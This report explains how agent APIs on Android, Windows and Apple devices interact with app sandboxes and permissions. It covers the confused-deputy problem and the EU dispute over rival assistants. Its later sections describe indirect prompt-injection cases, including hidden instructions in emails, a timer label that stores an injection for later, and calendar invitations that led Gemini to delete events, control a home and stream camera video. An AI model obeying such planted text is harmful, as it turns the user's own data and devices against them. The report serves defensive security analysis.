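# Security risks of agent APIs in operating systems

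## What is an agent API, and why does it strain the way operating systems protect apps?

An agent API is an interface through which an AI agent calls functions in other apps, or through which apps call or write to the agent. An agent here is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out for a user. The main consumer operating systems now have such interfaces: AppFunctions on Android, agent connectors on Windows and App Intents on Apple devices. Apps typically use them to offer tools to the agent. A tool is a single function, such as creating a calendar event, with a description that the model reads.

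Android's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants to add the ingredients of a noodle recipe in Lisa's email to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks the ingredients out of the message it gets back, and calls a function in the shopping-list app to add them. The user opens neither app. Data has moved from one app to another, and Lisa's words have shaped what the agent did. Operating systems normally restrict traffic between apps quite tightly, and their designers developed those restrictions before such agents existed.

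### How operating systems keep apps apart

The basic method is to isolate each app in its own sandbox. Android assigns every app a separate user ID and runs it in a separate process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses that ID to determine what the process can access. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, an app can't read another app's data or dial the phone without permission because its ID lacks the privileges. To break out of the sandbox on a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel.

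Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a similar design. Each third-party app has its own home directory and can reach other information only through services the system provides. An app needs entitlements to access user information and features such as iCloud. These are entries digitally signed into the app so that nobody can alter them afterwards.

Windows generally restricts apps less than phones do. Microsoft distinguishes AppContainer apps, which can reach only explicitly granted resources, from full-trust apps, which can reach most system resources directly. Full trust is the default for most apps built with WinUI 3, a Microsoft toolkit for desktop software. An agent that runs as a full-trust app can therefore reach far more than a phone app can, even before anyone connects it to anything else.

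All three systems attach permissions to an identity. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses "principal" for the entity that a system authorises and holds accountable. On a phone, the principal is in practice the app. When the user lets the camera app use the camera, the permission covers whatever the app does with it.

Apps still need to exchange data, so operating systems provide controlled channels. An Android app can share files through a content provider, a component that gives chosen data to other apps. The older method was to make a file readable by every app on the device, but Android now forbids this for apps that target Android 9 or later because it had leaked data and exposed apps to attack. An agent API is also a controlled channel, because each call passes through the operating system, which can check the caller (the program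 asking to run a tool) before the tool runs.

The scheme works reasonably well for apps because an app has a fairly fixed purpose. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an Android developer picks permissions from a list to suit a known set of tasks, and that a reviewer can analyse the code to see whether the app needs them. A reviewer has much less information about what an agent will do, because that depends on a request the user has not yet typed.

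### What happens inside an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It illustrates the loop with a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

1. An ordinary program around the model, the runtime, receives the request and assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next action. The context holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, remembered facts such as the user's location, and the request.
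2. The model reads the context and produces an output. If the output is a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, in this case a query to a weather service.
3. The runtime adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now has the forecast and calls the spreadsheet tool.
4. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the runtime reaches its limit on steps. The user then gets a report.

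The third step matters most for security. The context starts with only the runtime's material and the user's request. On each turn, the model computes an output from the context, and the runtime appends that output and the tool's result. After one call, the context may include a web page or an email from a stranger, and the model chooses its next action based on everything in the context.

Developers can mark where each part of the context came from and train the model to treat some parts only as data. Christodorescu and colleagues object that such training works only with some probability, whereas a processor that blocks execution of a protected region of memory does so every time. In their example, a check that correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit.

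Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents that people run on their own machines. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, whereas an operating system would keep the two in separate processes. None of the four is an assistant that Google, Microsoft or Apple ships, so the finding is not direct evidence of how those vendors filter what their models read. But agents in general use the same loop and need to feed results back into it.

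The same paper proposes mapping the parts of an agent onto those of an operating system. The model corresponds to the user, whose requests the system should check. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, and tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. On this view, a written instruction in the context, such as "never send files to strangers", is advice to the model. Later text can override it, so it cannot serve as a permission.

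### Three arrangements between agents and apps

**Apps offer tools to an agent.** The developer declares functions, the operating system keeps an index of them, and the agent searches the index and calls the functions it needs, as in the recipe example. Android's version resembles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes Windows agent connectors as MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the standard.

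**An agent accepts calls or text from apps.** Through the Agent Launchers feature in Windows, an app registers agents "so that other apps and experiences can invoke them", according to Microsoft's *Get started with Agent Launchers on Windows*. The program that starts an agent passes it a prompt and, optionally, a file. Microsoft intends the feature for agents that open a visible window and converse with the user, and excludes silent background automation. But the prompt still comes from another program, which may be relaying the user's words or may have written its own.

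**An agent uses an app through its screen, as a person would.** On Android, a framework called Computer Control lets an assistant preloaded by the manufacturer open apps in the background on a virtual display. According to Android's developer documentation, the assistant takes screenshots, infers what to do and operates the app's controls. The app's developer doesn't have to write any code to support this.

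This report uses "agent API" only for arrangements in which apps offer tools or agents accept calls. It also covers screen operation because that is the fallback. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) introduced screen operation for Google in February 2026 as a way to reach apps that have no dedicated integration yet. By May, Google was offering developers a choice between automation, which requires no code changes, and AppFunctions, which gives them more control (McCullough, 2026, *Building for the Intelligence System on Android*).

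The fallback has grown quickly. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 permitted apps on the stable release of Android 17 on 12 November 2026, up from six when the feature began rolling out in March. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so an impostor app does not qualify. When Siddiqui asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to order food, it filled the cart and left the payment to the user.

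Much of the measured evidence on attacks also comes from agents that operate screens, and it applies only partly to agent APIs. An agent that operates a screen sees whatever the screen shows, including private messages and notifications unrelated to the task. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to draft emails but never send them. With a tool interface, the app can offer a drafting function without a sending function, whereas an agent using the app's screen also has access to the send button.

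Rules are also easier to write for tools. Christodorescu and colleagues call it nonsensical to write a security policy at the level of clicks and keystrokes, because the position of a click does not show whether it buys something or closes a menu. A function name such as "create note" at least indicates what the call does. These are real advantages, and a success rate measured on screen agents may well overstate the risk from a narrow set of tools. But in the recipe example, Lisa's words reach the model whether the agent reads them from a screen or receives them from a function.

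### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone else leads to misuse its legitimate authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. So that the compiler could record statistics in a file in its own directory, the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for optional debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

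The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when the company later gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs were inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep updating the list of forbidden names. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was acting on its own authority or on the customer's, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and the idea did not extend easily to permissions over things other than files.

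Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. Its permission to write in the directory was what researchers call ambient authority, which applies to everything a program does, no matter who prompted the action. Hardy favoured using capabilities instead. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. Since a file's name alone would not grant access, the customer could not direct the output to the billing file without a ticket for it.

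### Why an agent fits the pattern

Suppose Lisa's email contains, below the recipe, an instruction for the agent to forward other messages to an outside address. The agent already has permission to call the email app's functions, because it needed that permission to find the recipe. If the model follows the instruction, the operating system allows the call because it comes from a known program with the right permission. The check depends on which program is calling and doesn't consider that the call was prompted by text from Lisa, or from someone who had got into her account.

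In indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by placing instructions in content the agent will read. The attacker does not need access to the agent itself, only a way to get text to it.

An agent closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but two differences make the agent harder to secure. The customer at Tymshare could mislead the compiler only through a field meant for a file name, while an agent may take direction from any text in its context. Also, the person who ran the compiler caused the damage, whereas the person who gives an agent its task is usually the victim. A rule limiting the program to its user's own authority would therefore have saved the billing file, but it does not protect the email of an agent's user.

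A developer also cannot simply forbid the model to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues compare prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches new code while it runs. A tool's description is outside text that is supposed to change the agent's behaviour, because the model learns how to use the tool by reading it. It is difficult to distinguish this useful influence from harmful influence.

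The classic way to limit the damage is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The system could clear the context and work out fresh permissions, which is safe but throws away what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to work out the new permissions while that context still contains a stranger's text.

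Five parties have a part in any such call:

- The **user** states the task, and owns the data and accounts that the agent can reach.
- The **agent** is the model together with its runtime, and usually holds the permissions.
- The **app offering the tool** supplies the function, the description that the model reads and the result that goes back into the context.
- The **author of outside content** wrote the email, web page or document that the agent reads, and need not have installed anything on the device.
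- The **platform** is the operating system and the company behind it, which decide which programs may call which functions.

One party can fill several of these roles. Google supplies both Android and Gemini, and a hostile app can both offer a tool and write the text that misleads the agent. Such an app may get the agent to do something the app's own permissions would not allow. This is privilege escalation (gaining access or powers beyond those a program was granted), even though no permission on the device has changed.

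Saltzer and Schroeder also said that a system should check every access to every object, and noted that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. The permission systems in Android, Windows and Apple's operating systems can identify the agent and the app it calls, but not the author of outside content the app returns, because that content arrives as the result of a call the system has already approved.

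## Which programs may call which functions on Android, Windows and Apple devices?

On Android, Google lets a few preinstalled assistants call functions in other apps. On Windows, Microsoft is testing a system that lets other companies' agents do so if they have a trusted signature and the user agrees. Apple's documentation lists only Apple's own features as callers.

### How a call works on Android

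Before the user asks for anything, the email app's developer writes a message-search function and marks it as an AppFunction, and the shopping-list app's developer does the same with a function that adds items. In Android's version of the example, the search function takes a query and returns a list of message summaries, while the other takes a list of items and returns the finished shopping list. Developers describe each function in code comments, which the agent later reads as the tool's description.

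When the developer builds the app, a Google library generates a schema, an XML file that lists every declared function with its parameters and the kind of result it returns. Android indexes this file when the user installs or updates the app. The index also records whether each function is switched on, because an app can turn its own functions off while it runs.

Suppose the user now asks Gemini for the ingredients.

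1. Gemini searches the index. Android checks that Gemini has permission to see other apps' functions and returns their descriptions.
2. The model reads the descriptions, chooses the email search and fills in the query from the user's words. Android has no part in this choice.
3. Gemini passes the call to Android, naming the email app, the function and the query. Android identifies Gemini and checks whether it may make the call.
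4. Android wakes the email app if necessary. The app runs the search and returns the summaries.
5. Gemini's runtime adds the summaries to the context. The model picks out the ingredients and calls the shopping-list function, and Android checks that call in the same way.

According to a reading of Android's source code that the developer utzcoz published in March 2026, Android first compares user IDs to confirm that the caller is the app it claims to be, and checks whether the call crosses from one user's profile into another's. It then looks for a ban by an employer that manages the phone. Next, it checks the agent's general permission and its grant for this particular app. Lastly, it confirms that the function is switched on. Android connects to the email app only after these checks.

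Both calls go through these checks. Lisa's message is in the context by the second call, but that doesn't affect any of the checks utzcoz lists.

Android also keeps a history of calls for seven days. Each entry shows which agent called which app, when, and for how long. It also includes a reason for the call, such as a question from the user or a scheduled task, but the agent supplies this reason in its request. If Lisa's email had prompted Gemini to make an extra call, the history would show the call but would probably still attribute it to the user's question.

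### The permission behind the call

An Android app can always call functions in its own package. To find or run functions in other apps, it needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission. As of November 2026, Google describes this as a privileged permission "which Android grants only to authorized system assistants".

"Privileged" is one of Android's protection levels, which determine how an app can obtain a permission. Android gives privileged permissions only to apps that the manufacturer has built into the phone's system software, so users can't grant them to a rival assistant they download. Android grants a "normal" permission at installation to any app that requests it.

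Google has prepared a different arrangement in Android's source code. *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, by MingWei, defines the permission in two ways and adds a switch to choose between them. When the switch is off, the permission is privileged. When it is on, the permission is normal, but the agent must also be on an approved list stored on the device, and the user can approve or refuse its access.

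Under the newer definition, access depends mainly on the list, which, according to utzcoz, identifies each agent by name and signing certificate. Android also records separately, for each pair of agent and app, whether access came with the phone and whether the user has since granted or refused it. The user's decision overrides an administrator's. Gemini could therefore have access to the shopping list app but not the email app, which would not be possible with a single permission for all apps.

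Google's own overview still called the permission privileged in November 2026, so a downloaded assistant can expect a refusal for now.

A second permission protects the app that offers the function. The developer puts the function in a service, a component that other programs can connect to, and requires connecting programs to hold BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE. That permission is reserved for the Android system, so a hostile app can't avoid the checks by connecting directly to the email app's search function.

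Very few agents and apps have used the whole AppFunctions process. In February 2026, McCullough reported that Gemini could find photos in Samsung Gallery on the Galaxy S26, and could work with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. In May, Android's overview still called AppFunctions experimental, and Google was giving only a limited number of apps and system agents access to the whole process. By November, Google had opened a developer preview for apps that want to work with Gemini. Developers apply to join and submit their apps through a Google console. Until an app's connection is published, only testers named by the developer can use it, and only in the version submitted. Google thus controls which apps Gemini will use as well as which assistants may call them.

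### What Android 17 changed

In Android 16, an app received the caller's name and signing details with each call. From Android 17, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*, the name is always blank and the signing details are always unknown. Google strongly recommends that functions behave the same for all callers, so that agents get predictable results.

An earlier design gave apps more control over which programs could call their functions. In source code hosted by the e Foundation, which maintains its own version of Android, an app could reject ordinary callers and accept only those with a separate "trusted" permission.

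Hiding the caller's identity prevents an app from favouring one company's agent over another's, an advantage that Google doesn't mention. But if the email app's developer learns that a particular agent mishandles private messages, the app can't block that agent without switching off the search function for every agent. It has to rely on Android and the user to keep that agent out.

Later changes gave users more control, though only for some apps. Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager* describes a setting that lets developers declare that an app supports user control while functions are in use. If the developer makes this declaration, Android does not automatically give the agent "always allow" access when the app is installed. Otherwise, the agent gets that access, and the user can restrict or block it later in the system settings. Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager*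 (2026), generated on 28 August, lists the setting as added in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, where 37 corresponds to Android 17.

If an email app has not made the change, Gemini could search the user's messages before Android has asked the user whether Gemini may use that app. Google says it will ignore the setting in a future release, presumably once it expects every app to support user control.

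Android 17 also narrows some kinds of access. A notes app can now offer a function that reads the current note, then withdraw the function when the user closes the screen. A program can have permission to search for functions without being able to run them, and it sees functions only in apps that Android already allows it to know about.

### How the same request would work on Windows

Windows puts a Microsoft program, the proxy, between the agent and the app. Microsoft introduced this arrangement as a public preview on 18 November 2025 (*Ignite 2025*, 2025). It is off until the user turns on a setting for experimental agentic features.

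On Windows, the developer of an email app would write an agent connector with a search tool, sign it, state the minimum capabilities it needs, and register it in the on-device registry. The connector can run on the PC or in the cloud. Windows also includes its own connectors for files and system settings.

With connectors for email and shopping lists, the recipe example (which is not Microsoft's own) would work roughly as follows on Windows. The user gives the task to an agent such as Anthropic's Claude or Manus, both of which Microsoft names as partners. The agent queries the registry, which returns the available connectors that meet Microsoft's requirements for signing and containment. The model selects the email search, and the agent sends the call to the proxy. The proxy identifies the agent, checks its permissions and logs the call. Under the standard security policy, Windows also prompts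 the user for consent the first time an agent requests access to sensitive information. The search results return to the agent, which then calls the shopping-list connector through the proxy.

Identifying the agent is harder on Windows than on Android, because each Android app has its own user ID, while ordinary Windows programs generally run under the account of the person using the PC. Origin's *ODR* (2026), a reverse-engineering study published in March, explains how the proxy identifies the agent. When a developer registers a connector, Windows rewrites the instruction for starting it, so an agent that follows the instruction starts the proxy instead. The proxy then collects the certificates, package identities and product names of the programs that led to its launch. It does not treat certain general-purpose programs, including Command Prompt and PowerShell, as the agent, presumably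 because almost anything could be using them.

After identifying the agent, the proxy checks whether the connector may run in the way requested and whether the user may access it. The connector runs under a separate account, so it needs explicit permission to reach the user's files. Microsoft also plans to give agents their own accounts, which would make it easier to tell their actions from the user's.

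Developers don't have to register their MCP servers, and an agent can connect to an unregistered server directly, without the proxy identifying the agent, asking for consent or logging the call. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by Origin, directly installed servers can't run in the contained agent process. An organisation that relies on the proxy's log could therefore see an agent's registered connectors but miss other tools it uses.

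The preview was still at an early stage in March 2026. Origin found it only in the Dev and Beta channels of Windows Insider, Microsoft's programme for testing unfinished versions of Windows. Apart from Origin's own test server, all eleven connectors on its machine came with Windows.

### Who can call an App Intent?

On Apple devices, the email app's developer would offer the search as an App Intent, an action that an app makes available to system features. To make it available to Siri's model, the developer has the intent adopt a schema, Apple's standard definition for a common type of action. *Secure your app*, a developer session at Apple's June 2026 conference, gives the example of an intent that deletes photos. Once this intent adopts the schema for deleting photos, Siri's model can read its definition and choose to run it.

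If both apps in the recipe example had suitable intents, Siri would search the email, pick out the ingredients and run the intent that adds them to the list. Before each action, the system would assess the risk to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. This assessment combines the current state of the system with the schema's risk rating, which is based on what the action can do. In principle, this lets Apple apply a stricter check once Lisa's email has entered the context. The checks that utzcoz found on Android include nothing equivalent.

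Apple lists Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts among the features that use App Intents. Developers who want to build their own agent can use a separate Apple framework, Foundation Models, and define the agent's tools within their app. Apple does not describe a way for a downloaded assistant to call another company's App Intents.

As of mid-2026, Apple's documents support the conclusion that only Apple's own features can call the intents. One developer session describes no way for other programs to call them, though that would be weak evidence by itself. Apple has also proposed a new system agent that would carry out requests from rival assistants, which would be unnecessary if those assistants could already call the intents themselves.

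| | Android AppFunctions | Windows agent connectors | Apple App Intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may call another app | Authorised system assistants, such as Gemini | Agents with a trusted signature, such as Claude and Manus | Apple features, including Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts |
| Who admits callers | Google and the phone's manufacturer; users can restrict access | Microsoft sets the requirements; users and administrators control access | Apple |
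| What the called app learns about the caller | Nothing from Android 17 onwards | Microsoft promises that each side can trust the other's origin, but gives no details of what the connector receives | The call comes from Apple's system |
| Whether an app can decline | It can withhold a function or switch it off, but only for all agents at once | Its developer can choose not to register a connector; users can disable connectors for each agent | Its developer can choose not to adopt a schema |
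| Release stage and date | Beta; developer preview for Gemini connections, November 2026 | Public preview from November 2025; Insider channels in March 2026 | Presented to developers in June 2026 |

### The dispute over rival agents

Android's restrictions keep hostile programs away from the email app, but they also keep out assistants that compete with Gemini. This may conflict with the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates large platforms it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give competitors free access to the Android features that its own services use.

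The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants. It published draft measures in April and adopted its final decision on 16 July. The decision is legally binding, but proceedings of this kind don't involve fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Google must open eleven features to rival assistants. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* mentions App Functions and Computer Control, Android's framework for operating the screen. Google must also let rivals work with some of its own apps, including Gmail and Calendar. Most of the changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. A user in France could then ask a downloaded assistant to find Lisa's recipe in their email. Android would have to let the assistant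 search the email app if the assistant was approved and both the user and the app had agreed to share that function.

The Commission argues for opening access because other assistants can't compete with Gemini on equal terms if they can't do the same things. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, where features such as acting in other apps are almost exclusively available to Gemini. Users have a good reason to stay with Google if a rival assistant, even one with a better model, can't add ingredients to a shopping list in another app.

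Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that a rival assistant needs access at every stage. It has to be easy to start, see relevant information, act on it, and run fast enough. Google controls both the operating system and a competing assistant, so a restriction at any one stage could hold a rival back. The Bruegel working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) makes a similar case and calls the draft measures well targeted.

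Competition could also benefit security. The Commission notes that users would be able to choose assistants with better privacy and security. At present, someone who doesn't trust Gemini with their email can refuse to use it, but can't install another assistant with the same access.

Critics also dispute the economic case. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argued that the draft would discourage innovation and regulate Google like a public utility. Apple objected that competitors would get free use of technology they had not paid to develop. The DMA can require equal access, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone gets more access. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argued in June that the easiest way for Google to comply would be to withdraw Gemini's integration from the EU.

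The most detailed security objections to wider access come from Apple (2026), in its response to the draft measures in May. Apple has an interest in the outcome, because it is subject to the same law and strongly opposes similar measures for its own devices, but its main technical argument deserves an answer. A sandbox limits the damage when an attacker takes over one app. If that app can also run functions in all the others, the attacker can use it to read messages, make purchases or change settings across the phone.

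Apple also argues that the list of available functions is itself sensitive, because it shows which apps someone has installed and how they might use them. It doubts that consent screens can solve these problems, since users would have to understand how permissions granted to several assistants interact. It argues that only the operating system can enforce rules across all apps.

Some of these objections apply less to Android as of late 2026, because it requires a separate permission for discovering functions and limits which apps a caller can see. Both measures offer some protection against profiling. Whether Google keeps them when it admits rivals will depend on the final implementation.

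Apple's argument about indirect prompt injection applies to Gemini too. Apple cites a study in which all thirteen leading models tested were vulnerable. That is a reason for caution about any agent that can act across apps, but it doesn't show that Google's agent is safer than a competitor's. Admitting more agents does increase the risk, because each has its own defences and an attacker who can get text to several of them needs only one to fail. Another company also gains access to the user's data, and may handle it less carefully than the platform's owner does.

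Apple's alternative is to place a trusted system agent between rival assistants and apps. In the recipe example, the downloaded assistant would send Apple's agent a request to find the ingredients and add them to the list. Apple's agent would decide what to allow and make the calls itself, so the assistant would never get direct access to the email app. Apple could also apply the same safeguards to every request.

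But the rival would then depend on Apple's agent to understand and complete the task. Apple says developers could still compete on the quality of their AI, integrations and expertise, but they would have little control over how well the agent acted in other apps. The system agent would also have to read Lisa's email, so it would need its own protection against instructions hidden there. Apple says EU regulators rejected all its proposals for introducing its new Siri AI and refused to discuss options that protected privacy and security (MacRumors, 2026). According to Daring Fireball, Apple is leaving Siri AI out of iOS 27 in the EU.

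The Commission's final measures partly meet the security objections. Google may require assistants to pass certification before they get access to five sensitive features, including App Functions and screen automation. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Independent organisations will take part in certification alongside Google, and applicants must get a decision within four weeks.

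According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the criteria require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and its developer to keep up with new vulnerabilities. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

This is a substantial change from the draft that Apple criticised, which would have opened access to any third-party app. It should help to keep out hostile and careless developers. It is less clear how well it will protect against prompt injection, because the criteria set no measurable level of resistance that an assistant must reach.

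The same vagueness worries those who want more competition. Google approves the certifying organisations, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. Wolters Kluwer's analysis contrasts this with an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit from access. One explanation it offers is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. Even so, a company that sets security requirements for its competitors could make them stricter than necessary. Testing Gemini against the same criteria and publishing the results would make this easier to detect.

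Google has appealed to the EU General Court, arguing that the Commission's orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (29 September 2026). Android is open in that users can install other assistants, but Google's documentation still reserves access to other apps' functions for authorised system assistants.

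Under the decision, Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, then publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May. The draft will be the first indication of how Google plans to assess whether a rival assistant is secure enough to search a user's email.

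## How does text written by a stranger become an action in an app?

Lisa's email could carry a hostile instruction as well as a recipe, and no model can yet tell the two apart every time.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers put markers between the user's request and Lisa's email, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the model's calculation strictly prevents the email from influencing which action the model chooses next. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug.

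Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which text from the developer and the user outranks text from tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that this training reduces the risk but does not remove it. Researchers have tested the hierarchy mainly on models by themselves, not on deployed agents.

The user would want the agent to follow some instructions in an email. If Lisa writes "buy fresh noodles, not dried", the agent should put fresh noodles on the list, even though her sentence has the same grammar as a hostile instruction.

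The consequences of an injection depend on what the agent can do. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) explains that an injection into a simple chat app might leak some data, whereas one into an agent with MCP tools could let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

### Changing a call, or choosing a different one

At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple distinguished two effects of an injection. In data poisoning, the attacker influences the arguments of a call, the values the agent fills in. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which call the agent makes.

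Suppose a user asks the agent to add the four lemons from an emailed recipe to a shopping list, and hidden text in the email leads the agent to add forty. This is data poisoning, because the agent calls the function the user expected but with a value someone else chose. If the hidden text leads the agent to play a song instead, it is action poisoning.

Apple's own examples are more serious. In one, a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In another, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the email's contents end up on the attacker's website.

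Action poisoning is easier for an operating system to catch. A permission that limited the agent to the email search and the shopping list would block the song, but it would allow the forty lemons because the caller, the app and the function are all correct. Android's seven-day history wouldn't help much either, since it records which app the agent called and when. Someone would have to look at the list to notice the mistake.

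### How a timer can carry an instruction

Apple illustrates these risks with an imaginary social network for tea drinkers. Its agent can order tea, which costs money, and publish posts, which could leak private information. Apple warns that even letting the agent set a brewing timer could be risky if the timer accepts a label, because someone could use an injection to store instructions there for a later attack.

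The sequence might run as follows.

1. The user asks the agent to plan a tea party. The agent reads a public post that contains an injection.
2. The agent sets a timer, which the user may well have wanted, and copies text from the post into the label.
3. The app saves the timer. The task ends, and the runtime clears the context.
4. A few days later, the user asks which timers are set. The agent reads the labels, and the stranger's text enters a new context.

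Clearing the context between tasks does not prevent this, because the text remains in the app. The text also now appears to come from a more trustworthy source, the user's own app. Apple advises developers to treat any input from an outside party as untrusted. This clearly covers the public post, but a developer could easily overlook the list of timers unless the app records where each label came from.

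The same thing can happen with any pair of functions where one saves free text and the other reads it back, such as those for notes, calendar descriptions or contact details. A developer who assessed each function separately would probably approve all of them. Removing the free text would prevent this, for example by letting the agent set a timer's duration but not its label, though the timer would be slightly less useful.

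### Three conditions for theft

Willison argues that users are in most danger when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content can carry instructions to the agent and the outside connection lets the agent send the private data out.

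An email inbox meets the first two conditions because it contains both the user's private messages and whatever strangers have sent. A function that sends messages or opens web pages meets the third. With an agent API, the inbox and this function may belong to different apps. The email app's developer may know nothing about the other app, and neither developer can see that the agent has access to both.

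Apple widens the third condition to include any action with a side effect, which covers attacks that steal nothing, such as deleting photos or spending money. Some of these attacks don't require private data, because an agent can delete a photo without knowing what is in it. The wider condition describes the danger more fully, but nearly every useful agent meets it, since an agent with no side effects can only answer questions. Developers therefore have to consider what each action could do if an attacker triggered it.

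### Marking and removing text

Apple recommends spotlighting, which means placing tags around untrusted text to mark it as data for the model. In Apple's Foundation Models framework, a developer can write code that runs just before each use of the model and adds tags to the results of a particular tool, such as one that fetches public posts. The tags last for one run of the model, so the code has to add them again on the next turn of the loop.

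Apple calls spotlighting probabilistic because an attacker may be able to write text that cancels its effect. Spotlighting also depends on the developer knowing which text to mark. In the timer example, code that marked public posts but not timer labels would leave the injection unmarked when it came back in a label.

Redaction replaces sensitive details, such as a card number in a past order, with a placeholder. It protects the details it removes better than spotlighting does, because the model can't leak a number it never received. But it only removes details that the redaction code recognises, and it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent delete files or order tea. It can also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked, since an agent that can't see an address may not be able to fill in a delivery form.

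Apple advises developers to rely first on deterministic measures, which work the same way every time, such as blocking risky actions on a locked device or asking the user to confirm them. Spotlighting is an extra defense that may become more effective as models improve.

### The calendar invitations that controlled Gemini

In early 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated injection attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). The attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer, and sent a calendar invitation, email or shared document containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked something routine, such as what meetings were coming up, Gemini read the invitation to answer.

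Some people set their calendars to accept invitations only from known senders. This would stop a stranger but not a colleague or a former partner, and the researchers also considered such attackers.

The results ranged from unpleasant to dangerous. Gemini insulted the user, promoted an investment and deleted a calendar event. It turned on a boiler and opened an apartment's windows. It also revealed the device's approximate location, the titles of meetings and the subject of an email.

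Google had designed Gemini to contain this kind of problem. Separate agents handled the calendar, the home and other services, each with its own private context, and only a coordinating model could start another agent. But each agent passed its output, including the hostile text, to the coordinating model, so an invitation read by the calendar agent could lead to an action by the home agent.

On Android, the attack could extend to other apps on the phone. Gemini launched Zoom, which the user had already allowed to use the camera, and Zoom then streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Neither the attacker nor the calendar agent needed camera permission. The attack escalated privileges through two deputies in turn, since Gemini misused its authority to open apps and Zoom provided access to the camera. Gemini launched the apps with its own utility rather than through AppFunctions,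 but a function that started a video call would create the same risk.

The paper counts fourteen scenarios and rates ten of them as high risk or worse. Not all fourteen were new demonstrations. To show that false information could be planted in Gemini's long-term memory, the researchers relied on an earlier blog post, and they described a self-spreading worm as something attackers could build from the other techniques. The study is strong evidence that these attacks were possible in early 2025, but it doesn't give a success rate. Its likelihood scores reflect what an attacker would need, such as equipment and expertise.

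Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect injections. Google described the techniques as theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them working on Google's products. The researchers estimated that the defences they proposed would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but that estimate doesn't measure how well Google's changes worked.

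### What phone agents do with hostile text

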